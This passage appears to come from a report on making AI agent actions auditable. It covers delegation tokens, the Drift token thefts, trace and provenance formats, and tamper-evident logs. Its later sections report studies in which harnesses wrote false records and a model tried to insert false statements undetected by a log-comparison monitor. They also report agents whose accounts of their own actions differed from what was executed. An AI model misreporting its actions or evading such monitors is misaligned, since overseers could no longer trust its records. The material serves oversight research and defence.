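At 09:00 only "read receipts" is in all three sets. Maria and the receipt reader can both delete receipts, but Maria never gave that permission to the expense agent, so the expense agent could not pass it on. After 10:00 the middle set is empty, so the intersection is empty too.

According to Tallam, existing policy software typically checks only the latest caller, so it would allow the deletion in this case. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with more authority than its caller misuses that authority on the caller's behalf. RFC 8693 does not solve the problem by itself, because services that follow it ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. The authorisation server therefore has to work out the intersection in step 4 and put only the result in the scope field. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A)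 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard OpenID Connect, is stricter because it requires systems to validate the whole chain and forbids any step from passing on more authority than the delegator has.

Tallam's reference implementation restricted authority correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision, though Tallam has not yet tested a full system on a live agent benchmark. Getting every organisation in the chain to use the same permission names is harder than calculating the intersection, because a computer can't intersect "receipts.read" with "finance-basic" unless somebody has defined how they relate. The intersection also limits only the kinds of operation, so the receipt reader could open four years of Maria's receipts with a permission it needed only for November.

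### What to log instead of the secret

A log that contained the tokens themselves would let any reader use the ones that were still valid. The record needs only enough to identify each token and describe its authority:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Token identifier or fingerprint | Matching the logs of the agent, the authorisation server and the service |
| Fingerprint of the earlier token | Rebuilding the chain, since the new token need not refer to the old one |
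| Issuer, subject and all actors | Finding who vouched for the request, on whose behalf and through which agents |
| Scopes requested and scopes granted | Comparing what the agent asked for with what it got |
| Audience and expiry | Checking where and when the token was valid |
| Resource, operation and result | Establishing the authority used |
| Time and network address | Recognising a stolen token |

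A fingerprint here is a digest of the token. The digest is safe to log because a well-made token is too long and random to guess. Passwords that people choose are easier to guess, so the log should identify them with an arbitrary label instead of a digest.

Both the requested and the granted scopes are worth logging, because RFC 8693 lets the authorisation server omit the scope from its response if it granted exactly what the client requested. A recorder that saved only responses would then have no scopes for the most ordinary requests. The harness may also be unable to read the token, because its format can be private to the server and the service. It can then log the fingerprint and the time, but the investigator has to get the other fields from the authorisation server's log.

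The harness should attach the access token after the model writes its tool call, which keeps the secret out of the context and therefore out of the trace.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how a delegation chain breaks in practice. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task or that the system chose the skill during the run. Nian and colleagues suggest measuring the share of actions for which the full chain is preserved. Nobody seems to have published that figure for systems in use. The paper does report 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects. These suggest that the basics are often missing, but they are not a count of broken chains.

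They also separate who had permission from who caused the outcome. If the receipt reader had deleted the duplicates, its tokens would have led back to Maria, who had nothing to do with the hidden text. An investigator would need the trace to find the cause.

### Where the chain gets lost

*AI Identity* (2026) explains why developers often end up with poor records of authority. OAuth was designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and authority passes only once, from the user to one program. Agents work when nobody is there and pass tasks on. Without changes to OAuth, developers tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token, so the record doesn't show that an agent acted, or to give it a broad key that doesn't expire, so the record doesn't show which user it acted for.

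If nine agents share a service account and log in to the file store as "automation", the store's log can't show which agent took an action. The harness logs may still identify the agent if they are complete and their clocks agree, but giving each agent its own account is more reliable.

No one decided to delegate the administrator key in Maria's case, so it would not appear in the authorisation server's log or the manifest's permission fields. Programs usually inherit the environment variables of whatever started them, and developers often keep keys there. Starting the harness with an empty environment and adding credentials by name prevents it from inheriting keys this way.

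A long-lived token may outlast the reason for it. If somebody creates a key in March for a task that ends in April, and an agent uses the key after that, the log will record a valid credential but not whether anyone still wanted the agent to have it.

Delegation between companies is harder to record because each company's server has records only of its own people and agents. Suppose a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent, and the insurer's server issues a token for its internal systems that names only the hospital's agent. The clinician who authorised the claim then appears only in the hospital's log. McGuinness (2026) says in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards provide building blocks for such cases but no consistent way to represent the actors, so companies rely on their own conventions.

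### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A complete and accurate chain can still identify the wrong actor if somebody has stolen the token. This happened in August 2025 with tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Investigators hired by Drift's owner, Salesloft, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to the company's security page, the *Trust Center*. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

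*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that the intruder used the tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder mainly targeted customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use for sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

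The attack used genuine tokens, so it did not need a flaw in Salesforce. The requests would normally appear in a customer's log as coming from the Drift integration. Nested actor fields would not have helped, because copying a token also copies the delegation chain inside it.

One of the customers, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in with the integration's credential on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking limits. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. They also found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, which customers may have pasted in when asking for help. A stolen agent trace could expose secrets in the same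 way if it contained them.

The network address was the best clue. Salesloft told customers that real Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, so a successful login from anywhere else was suspect. Some requests also came from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A record of only tokens and scopes would have omitted both the address and the program name. Investigators could also compare the service's log with the agent's own trace. If the service logged a large export that is missing from the trace, somebody else may have used the token, or the recorder may have failed.

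Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect their accounts but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August. The known damage was limited to Salesforce until 28 August, when Google reported that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The investigation had started with the tokens the intruder had used, but the response had to cover everything that Drift held. Customers who had a list of their Drift connections could start revoking them immediately.

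Cloudflare recommends restricting such connections to known addresses and binding sessions, so that a stolen credential is harder to use elsewhere. A token can also be tied to a private key, so that the service accepts it only from a program that proves it has the key. A copied token would then be useless on its own, but this might not stop an intruder who was already inside Drift's cloud environment and could also reach the key.

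### Identity standards for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes *traceable identity* among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, along with non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. To delegate, an agent would have to obtain a new token for the other agent, as in the exchange above, instead of passing on its own. The identifier lets other parties check which agent they are dealing with, helps investigators attribute actions, and lets someone cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

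An agent's identifier, like a model's name, can stay the same when the system behind it changes. The Consensus therefore recommends that model developers announce material changes, such as new fine-tuning, and that organisations deploying agents have the agents' credentials checked again afterwards. It also calls for a clear policy on whether the credentials of agents that keep working after the user's session ends should expire, pass to someone else or need new approval.

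Official standards cover only part of this. RFC 8693 is a finished specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, but it was not written for AI agents and leaves much to each deployment. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* is an individual's draft dated 30 April 2026, and that version expired on 1 November. Its working copy distinguishes the registered software, the person who gave the authority and the actor using it, a distinction that systems may otherwise have to infer. This would help where one registered product runs many agents.

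In 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, launched an initiative on agent standards, and a Chinese national committee was developing standards for agent identifiers and credentials. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities.

Some companies already sign their agents' requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its outgoing web requests so that a website can verify they came from that agent. The signature doesn't show what the user had allowed the agent to do.

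### Identifiers and the people behind them

If an agent works for one person and uses the same identifier everywhere, the identifier can also be used to track that person. A pharmacy, a bank and a dating site could combine their logs and learn a great deal about them. South and colleagues add that login providers such as Google could do this even more easily, because they handle every authentication and can see which services each agent visits.

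With *pairwise pseudonyms*, the provider gives each service a different identifier for the same agent or user, so that services can't match their logs. With *selective disclosure*, the agent proves only what the service needs, for instance that its user is an adult. RFC 8693 also allows a token's subject to be a pseudonym. The provider can still see everything when pseudonyms are used. Digital credentials that an agent can present without contacting a central provider avoid this, but the software for tasks such as revoking them is less mature.

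Pseudonyms also make some investigations harder. If an agent misbehaves at five shops under five identifiers, each shop sees only its own incident, and only the provider can establish that the same agent was involved. Somebody has to decide when the provider must reveal the connection, and the provider must have kept the records linking the identifiers.

The objection is strongest for personal agents. An employer already knows which employee an expense agent works for, and has good reason to keep that link. For agents that deal with the public, a reasonable compromise is a permanent identifier for the product and its version, a new identifier for each run, and a pseudonym for the person. A shop could then report a faulty agent product or block a particular run without learning who the customer was, and an authorized investigator could ask the provider for the name. Users would still have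 to trust the provider not to use the same records to profile them.

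## Recording the execution

A credential log can show that the expense agent used Maria's authority for a request. But an investigator needs the trace to find out what the agent had read beforehand, whether it had already tried something else, and how the request ended.

### Steps, times and parent links

Recording software usually stores a trace as a set of *spans*. Each span describes one step and includes its name, start and end times, outcome, and details such as a tool's arguments. It also includes the identifier of its *parent*, the larger step that contains it.

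Suppose Maria asks the expense agent to email her November claim to the accounts department. Company rules forbid sending bank statements by email, and the manifest requires approval for every email. The trace might look like this (an invented example):

| Span | Parent | Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:00:00–09:02:41 | Whole run | Completed |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00:02–09:00:09 | Model call | Draft A, with a bank statement attached |
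| 3 | 1 | 09:00:09–09:00:10 | `send-email` with draft A | Refused under the bank-statement rule |
| 4 | 1 | 09:00:10–09:00:16 | Model call | Draft B, without the statement |
| 5 | 1 | 09:00:16–09:02:40 | `send-email` with draft B | Completed |
| 6 | 5 | 09:00:16–09:02:08 | Request for approval | Maria approved draft B |
| 7 | 5 | 09:02:08–09:02:38 | First attempt to send | No reply after 30 seconds |
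| 8 | 5 | 09:02:38–09:02:40 | Second attempt to send | Mail server accepted the message |

The agent retried twice in this run. After the refusal, the model wrote a different email and made a new tool call. After the timeout, the harness resent the same email, as the parent links show: spans 7 and 8 both belong to span 5. An auditor would want to read the new email in case the agent was trying to get around the rule. The resend raises the more ordinary question of whether the accounts department received two copies.

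Few traces contain this much detail. Nian and colleagues found that current tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. A log that kept only the successful steps would show the model writing draft B and the tool sending it, but not the harness blocking an earlier version.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a recorder that does keep refusals. Each refused step gets its own entry with a digest of the blocked content, so an investigator who has draft A could confirm that it was the blocked draft, even though the log doesn't contain Maria's bank statement. A step's parent is the step it follows on from, and the step's identifier is a digest of the parent's identifier, the kind of step, the attempt number and the input. Two identical emails sent at different points in a run therefore have different identifiers.

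### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Traces from different products are hard to combine if each product uses its own names for the same things. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. The span for invoking an agent must record the operation and the provider, as well as the agent's version and the requested model where available. The conventions also recommend recording the model that answered, token counts and settings such as temperature.

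The conventions make recording the chat history and the standing instructions opt-in. This is understandable, since both can be long and private, but a default trace of Maria's run would show two model calls and neither draft. The conventions also have no predefined operation for an approval or a refusal. Developers can add their own fields for these, but other companies' software may not recognise those fields.

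The conventions are still changing. Versions 1.37 to 1.41 renamed the provider field and added conventions for MCP and retrieval, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Older recording software is supposed to keep producing the old format unless the user opts in to the new one, so two harnesses can record the same call under different field names. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. As of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Until they are stable, it makes sense to store the version of the conventions with every trace, because a search under the new field name will miss older records.

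### From a trace to a provenance graph

A parent link shows which step contains another, but not what information a step relied on. In the table above, only the wording of the results connects Maria's approval to draft B. A *provenance graph* records such connections explicitly.

The standard vocabulary is PROV, from the web standards body W3C. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node:

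- An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or an email draft.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so Maria counts as an agent here too.

The same run as a graph would include these relations:

```text
draft A          was generated by      model call (span 2)
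span 3           used                  draft A
refusal          was generated by      span 3
span 4           used                  draft A, refusal
draft B          was generated by      span 4
draft B          was derived from      draft A
span 6           used                  draft B
span 6           was associated with   Maria
approval         was generated by      span 6
span 7           used                  draft B, approval
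span 8           used                  draft B, approval
server receipt   was generated by      span 8
expense agent    acted on behalf of    Maria
```

An investigator can follow the graph back from the mail server's receipt to the approval and check that Maria approved the same draft that the agent sent. If the model had edited the email after she approved it, the last span would have used a new draft, C, with no approval attached.

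The harness can log most of these relations as they happen, except "was derived from". W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but nobody would normally say the painting derives from that paint. Similarly, the second model call used draft A, but someone has to compare the two texts to establish that draft B is a revision of it. PROV does not specify how to decide this.

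PROV predates language-model agents, so it has no specific terms for prompts or model invocations. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a special kind of PROV agent, and tool executions and model invocations as activities. Each model invocation uses a prompt and a model, whose name, provider and settings are recorded, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent.

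This approach has been applied to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which prints an object layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An AI agent then asks GPT-4o which setting to use. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the object. If somebody notices a strange decision at layer 2, a backward search through the graph finds the prompt, the model's response, the scores and the original sensor readings. A forward search finds the later decisions that relied on the strange one.

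The forward search is likely to find too much. Since every decision uses the previous one, the search reaches all the remaining layers, including those where the agent would have chosen the same setting anyway. The result still helps an engineer decide which parts of the object to inspect.

Souza and colleagues evaluate their software by demonstrating it on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They show that the software can answer five types of such questions, but they do not measure how often a graph is complete. The first implementation records only the agent's name and identifier, although the format can also store the versions of the model and tools.

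### Three places to put the recorder

How complete a trace can be depends on which software writes it:

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The stated purpose of each step, the plan and how the agent read the results | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| The harness, or a proxy in front of the tools | Exact arguments and responses, refusals, approvals and retries | Calls that bypass it, and what a program does once it has started |
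| The operating system or the receiving service | Commands, files and network connections, or the requests that arrived | The purpose of an action, what the model had read, and calls that the harness refused |

In Maria's run, only the harness could reliably record the refusal, because the first email never reached the mail server. But the harness has no record of what happened to the first attempt to send draft B, which got no reply. The mail server's log would show whether it received one message or two.

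A recorder in the harness covers only the calls that developers route through it. Syed and Silaghi measured this by placing an independent proxy outside their recorder to count the actual calls. The recorder captured all 360 events when they routed both model and tool calls through it, but missed 120 tool events when they routed only model calls and 240 model events when they routed only tool calls. The application behaved normally in every case, so nobody would have noticed the gaps from the results. The test covered selected versions of a few frameworks on a small, fixed task, and it doesn't rule out gaps elsewhere, such as in background calls.

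A recorder in the harness adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and records the arguments, output, time and decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model call typically takes between one and thirty seconds. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which may be a bigger practical problem than the delay if a person has to review them. It recorded who made each call more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. Some of the researchers who reported these results also built Aegis.

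### Comparing the agent's account with independent logs

An agent's own report is the least reliable of these records, but it contains information the others lack. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, a March 2026 paper by two engineers at Oracle, gives the example of an agent investigating a database that users can't reach. In one run, the agent checks whether the database is accepting connections because that is next in its plan. In another, it makes the same check because it noticed a code in the error message. The tool calls are identical, so the two runs look the same in a log that records only those calls.

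The paper proposes an *Agent Execution Record*, in which the agent fills in three fields at every step: what it intends, what it concludes from the tool's result, and how that changes its strategy. The record also keeps each version of the plan, with a link to the step that caused the change. The final diagnosis lists the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected. Because the fields are the same in every run, a company can search thousands of runs for patterns, such as how often the agent changes its plan after the first step.

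Since the agent writes this record itself, the design adds three independent recorders, or interceptors:

1. A proxy around each MCP server logs every request and response.
2. A hook in the shell, the program that runs typed commands, logs each command before it runs.
3. A background program logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes in its working folders.

The agent can read these logs but not edit them. After the run, a program called a reconciler compares them with the agent's record. It looks for calls that the agent didn't report, reported calls that never happened, and differences in the tool's name or input. In the paper's example, an agent reports that it searched the Montreal region when the request it sent specified Ashburn. The reconciler combines the results of these checks into a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

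An agent that reports 99 harmless calls correctly but omits one deletion still gets a high score, so the list of mismatches matters more than the score. The interceptors also miss some actions. If the agent starts a Python script that contacts a website directly, the shell log contains the command that started the script but not the request to the website.

No measured fidelity scores are available yet. The paper describes a planned evaluation in which experts would also judge whether the stated intentions are correct. Its only figures are rough storage estimates for an imagined ten-step investigation: 25 to 130 kilobytes for the Agent Execution Record, compared with about 560 kilobytes for saving the agent's full state at each step. Even if the evaluation goes well, the interceptors can confirm the agent's actions but not its stated reasons.

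### What an auditor needs from the record

Whether a record is good enough depends on what it is for. Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability*, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. *Auditability*, the property that makes this possible, means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence.

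They divide auditability into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields in each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals, and how much is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
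| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Strength of the protection against later changes |

The framework uses two measures for some dimensions because a record can score well on one and poorly on the other. A log of every tool call without the arguments has perfect coverage but is nearly useless. A record that covers 90% of phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

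Suppose the expense agent sends ten emails in a week, and an auditor needs the recipient, content, result and approval for each one. The log contains nine of the emails, and each entry is missing only the approval.

- The action coverage rate is 9/10 = 0.9.
- The record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields among the recorded actions, which is 3/4 = 0.75. This is a different measure from the fidelity score in the Agent Execution Record.
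- Of the 40 fields the auditor needed, 27 survive. Record fidelity doesn't reflect the whole loss, because it ignores the email that is missing altogether.

Despite these respectable-looking figures, the auditor can't tell whether even one email complied with the rule that every email needs approval. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Checking a rule has three possible outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the outcome is always the third. More entries in the same format wouldn't help, but a separate log of approvals would, provided that each approval identified its email and the auditor counted that log as part of the record.

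The average also doesn't show which fields are missing. If each entry had lost a different field, record fidelity would still be 0.75, but the auditor could check the approval for most of the emails. If the company has five rules and two of them depend on approval, the auditor can use the log in the example to check at most three, or 60%. That figure is more informative than the fidelity score, so a company should write down its rules and the fields each one needs before it chooses a log format.

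Even when every field is present, the auditor may not get an answer. The nine entries include recipients, so the auditor can check whether any of those emails went outside the company. If one did, the agent broke a rule against external email, but if none did, the auditor still can't conclude that the agent complied, because the tenth email has no entry.

The framework covers rules that a computer can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It can't yet handle rules that depend on the meaning of a text, such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer". A company also has to set its own minimum value for each measure, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how to choose it. They haven't yet fully audited a working system, so the framework is so far more a checklist than a tested method.

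### When an event is missing from the log

If an agent sends ten emails in a week but the log records only nine, an auditor who has only the log can't distinguish this from a week in which the agent sent nine. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage likewise does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

How much a missing entry means depends on how reliable the recorder is. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not send a certain email, and knows that the recorder captures 90% of emails at random. If the log has no entry for it, the probability that the agent sent it is

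(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

This is much lower than 50%, but it is hardly proof. Recorders also seldom fail at random. If the agent would have used a script that bypassed the harness, the harness would have no entry whether or not the agent sent the email, so the missing entry is not evidence either way.

A missing entry is strong evidence only if the record is known to be complete for that type of event. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in RADAR, software that checks the work of data-analysis agents. If an agent looks for rows where the country is "United States", and a complete list of the values in that column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, it allows the query, because the value may appear further down. To check whether its list is complete, RADAR counts the distinct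 values in the column and compares that count with the length of the list.

Similarly, a harness can number tool calls in order, so that a gap reveals a lost entry. It can also log the start and end of each phase, as Nian and colleagues suggest, and write "no approval required" instead of leaving the approval field empty. These measures don't capture calls that bypass the harness, so the investigator needs the receiving service's log for those.

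### The order of events and their causes

The order of steps in a trace doesn't show that one step caused the next, though people naturally read it that way. If the agent read a receipt at 09:00 and attached a bank statement two seconds later, the timing alone doesn't show that the receipt caused the attachment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, therefore leaves time order out of the relations in its provenance graph. Each step has a timestamp, but connecting two steps requires a reason other than their order.

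They also recommend recording where each connection came from, and distinguish three main origins:

- *Instrumented*: the harness logged it, for example that the second model call used the refusal.
- *Inferred*: a person or a model worked it out afterwards, for example that draft B is a revision of draft A.
- *Declared*: the agent reported it, for example by writing that it removed the statement because of the company's rules. This is the weakest.

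Causes are mostly inferred. An exception is when the harness itself starts one step in response to another, as when a timeout triggers a retry. In other cases, the investigator has to ask what would have happened otherwise. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a party *p*, such as the developer of a skill, to a harm *ω* in a run *τ* as

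*κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]*,

where *τ₋ₚ* is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised.

Suppose the expense agent had loaded a third-party skill that told it to attach all supporting documents. An investigator reruns the task 20 times with the skill and 20 times with a neutral replacement. The agent attaches the bank statement in 18 runs with the skill and 3 with the replacement, so the skill's estimated contribution is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. This is good evidence that the skill makes the mistake more likely, but it doesn't prove that the skill caused the mistake on the morning in question, since the agent sometimes makes it without the skill. Hu and colleagues treat this quantity as a theoretical reference point that investigators can approximate but not observe directly.

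A claim about responsibility usually includes a claim about causes. A trace can show that one agent sent another a message, but showing that the message caused the loss requires further evidence, such as reruns of the task.

### A complete record can lead to a wrong answer

A trace can be complete and accurate while the agent's answer is false. If the expense agent opens the travel policy, which sets a hotel limit of €150, but tells Maria that the limit is €180, the trace will show that the agent consulted the right document before answering. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the answer with the policy.

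Wang and colleagues separate the record of execution from the record of evidence because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false note in the agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A citation doesn't show that a claim is supported either, since the agent declared the link itself and the cited page may not support the claim.

Such errors are common in data analysis. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which an existing agent, DS-STAR, had scored zero on three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting any failure. The trace of such a run has no failed steps. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so every row of one list was paired with every row of the other, producing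 a tidy table with 25 rows instead of five.

RADAR catches some of these errors because it requires the agent to declare the inputs and purpose-built operation for each step, then compares them with what it has observed in the data. In the ranking task, it rejected the merge, and the agent paired the rows by rank instead. Across 1,054 tasks with the same model, RADAR had 289 silent errors and DS-STAR had 405. Among delivered answers, the share with errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share that used the wrong data or the wrong part of it fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect a merge with no matching condition much more easily than an agent's choice of the wrong year.

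Better evaluation would help. No benchmark in Wang and colleagues' catalogue tests the complete chain from an agent's sources through its actions to its final claims. Most cover one part, such as whether a citation supports a sentence or which step caused a failure.

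## Protecting and keeping the record

A trace is useful as evidence only if nobody has changed it since the run. People with a reason to change it, such as an engineer whose mistake it documents or an intruder using an administrator's account, often have access to it. Companies can protect a trace with append-only storage, hash chains, signatures and outside anchors, each of which addresses a weakness in the one before.

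### From append-only storage to outside anchors

*Append-only* storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. This prevents ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show whether someone has altered the log. An administrator could turn the restriction off, edit an entry and turn it back on, and the log would look normal.

A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. The logger gives each entry a digest that covers both the entry and the previous digest:

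*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)*

Here *rᵢ* is the text of entry *i*, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two pieces of data, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. The last part of Maria's expense run might look like this as a chain (the digests are invented and cut short):

| Entry | Text | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness refused draft A | *h₁* = 5d1e |
| 2 | Maria approved draft B | *h₂* = a94c |
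| 3 | Mail server accepted draft B | *h₃* = 07f2 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "Maria approved draft C". An auditor who recomputes its digest gets c3b8, which doesn't match the stored a94c. If the culprit also replaces a94c with c3b8, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the logger computed 07f2 from a94c. If the culprit recomputes that digest too, the whole chain will verify. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log, so a chain alone reveals an edit only if the culprit can't rewrite everything after it.

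Deleting the last entry is even easier. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain that ends in a94c, and nothing in them shows that a third entry existed. An auditor will notice the deletion only if somebody stored 07f2 elsewhere.

*Signatures* make rewriting harder. The logger signs each digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A culprit without the private key can't sign the recomputed digests, but can still delete the last entry undetected because the remaining signatures are genuine. Anyone who holds the private key can also rewrite the log and sign it again. If the harness holds the key, anyone who controls the harness can do the same.

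*Anchoring* means giving the latest digest to an outsider. If the company had anchored 07f2 at 09:05, an auditor could later detect both the rewritten chain and the missing entry. The aiAuthZ system checks agents' permissions on a separate machine and records its decisions in such a chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that only an outside anchor can expose tampering by someone with enough access to rewrite the entire log.

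*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several possible anchors. A timestamping service signs the digest together with the time. A transparency log is a public append-only list that outsiders can check for changes, and a public blockchain spreads copies of the digest over many computers. Each requires trust in a different party, but all of them, unlike a second log under the operator's control, remove the need to trust only the operator.

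*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines entries in batches because anchoring each one separately would be slow and expensive. The usual method is a Merkle tree, in which the logger hashes the entries' digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one digest is left to anchor. An auditor can then confirm that a given entry was in a batch of 1,024 using ten further digests, without seeing the other entries. Entries have no outside protection until they are anchored, so a company that anchors hourly could lose or alter up to an hour of its log without detection.

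Nian and colleagues rank integrity on four levels: none (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) and signed (3). The scale has no level for anchoring. A signed log whose key is stored in the harness would get the top score, even though an unsigned hash chain with an outside anchor gives better protection against an operator rewriting old entries.

### Valid chains with false or missing entries

All four methods protect entries already in the log, but they don't establish that those entries are true or that the log contains every event. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

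In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, but the chain still verified in all 28.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps from this or a similar cause. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all came from SWE-agent.

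Careful reading is not a good substitute for independent evidence. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, but also 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

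As the example of the ten emails showed, an auditor who has only the log can't tell an email that was left out of it from one that the agent never sent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing doesn't change this, because the digests, signatures and anchors are the same whether or not an unlogged email was sent. The agent's log alone can therefore never confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email."

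Refuting the claim takes less evidence, because one email the agent sent without approval is enough, provided that the log of approvals is independent and complete. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four, so at least one email sent from the account isn't in the agent's log. But a person could have sent it from the same account, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the agent did.

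### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues also tested a second log that the harness doesn't write. A proxy recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, while another program recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Software then compared this outside log with the harness's record. Anything only in the outside log was an omission from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record was an addition or a rewrite.

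In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about additions or rewrites on the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of those records, but these were real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. This is much stronger evidence for comparing logs than was available for the Agent Execution Record, whose similar reconciler had no measured results.

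The method also did fairly well against a model that knew the full rules and tried to add false statements that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line fix, all 50 new attempts failed, though the stricter rule wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

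Recording the processes also proved necessary. In 11 runs, the harness reported to the model that a failing test had passed and wrote the same false result in its record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result too, but the process log showed that the test had failed.

The outside log can miss a tool's final output, because that output may never go back to the model. The process log then shows only whether the program succeeded. The method also assumes an honest operator. To check this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so it's unclear how well the rules would work for tasks that take days.

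False records also occur outside experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, some recorded commands differed from those executed, always on a small scale. METR, an evaluation organisation, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research after a security incident at OpenAI.

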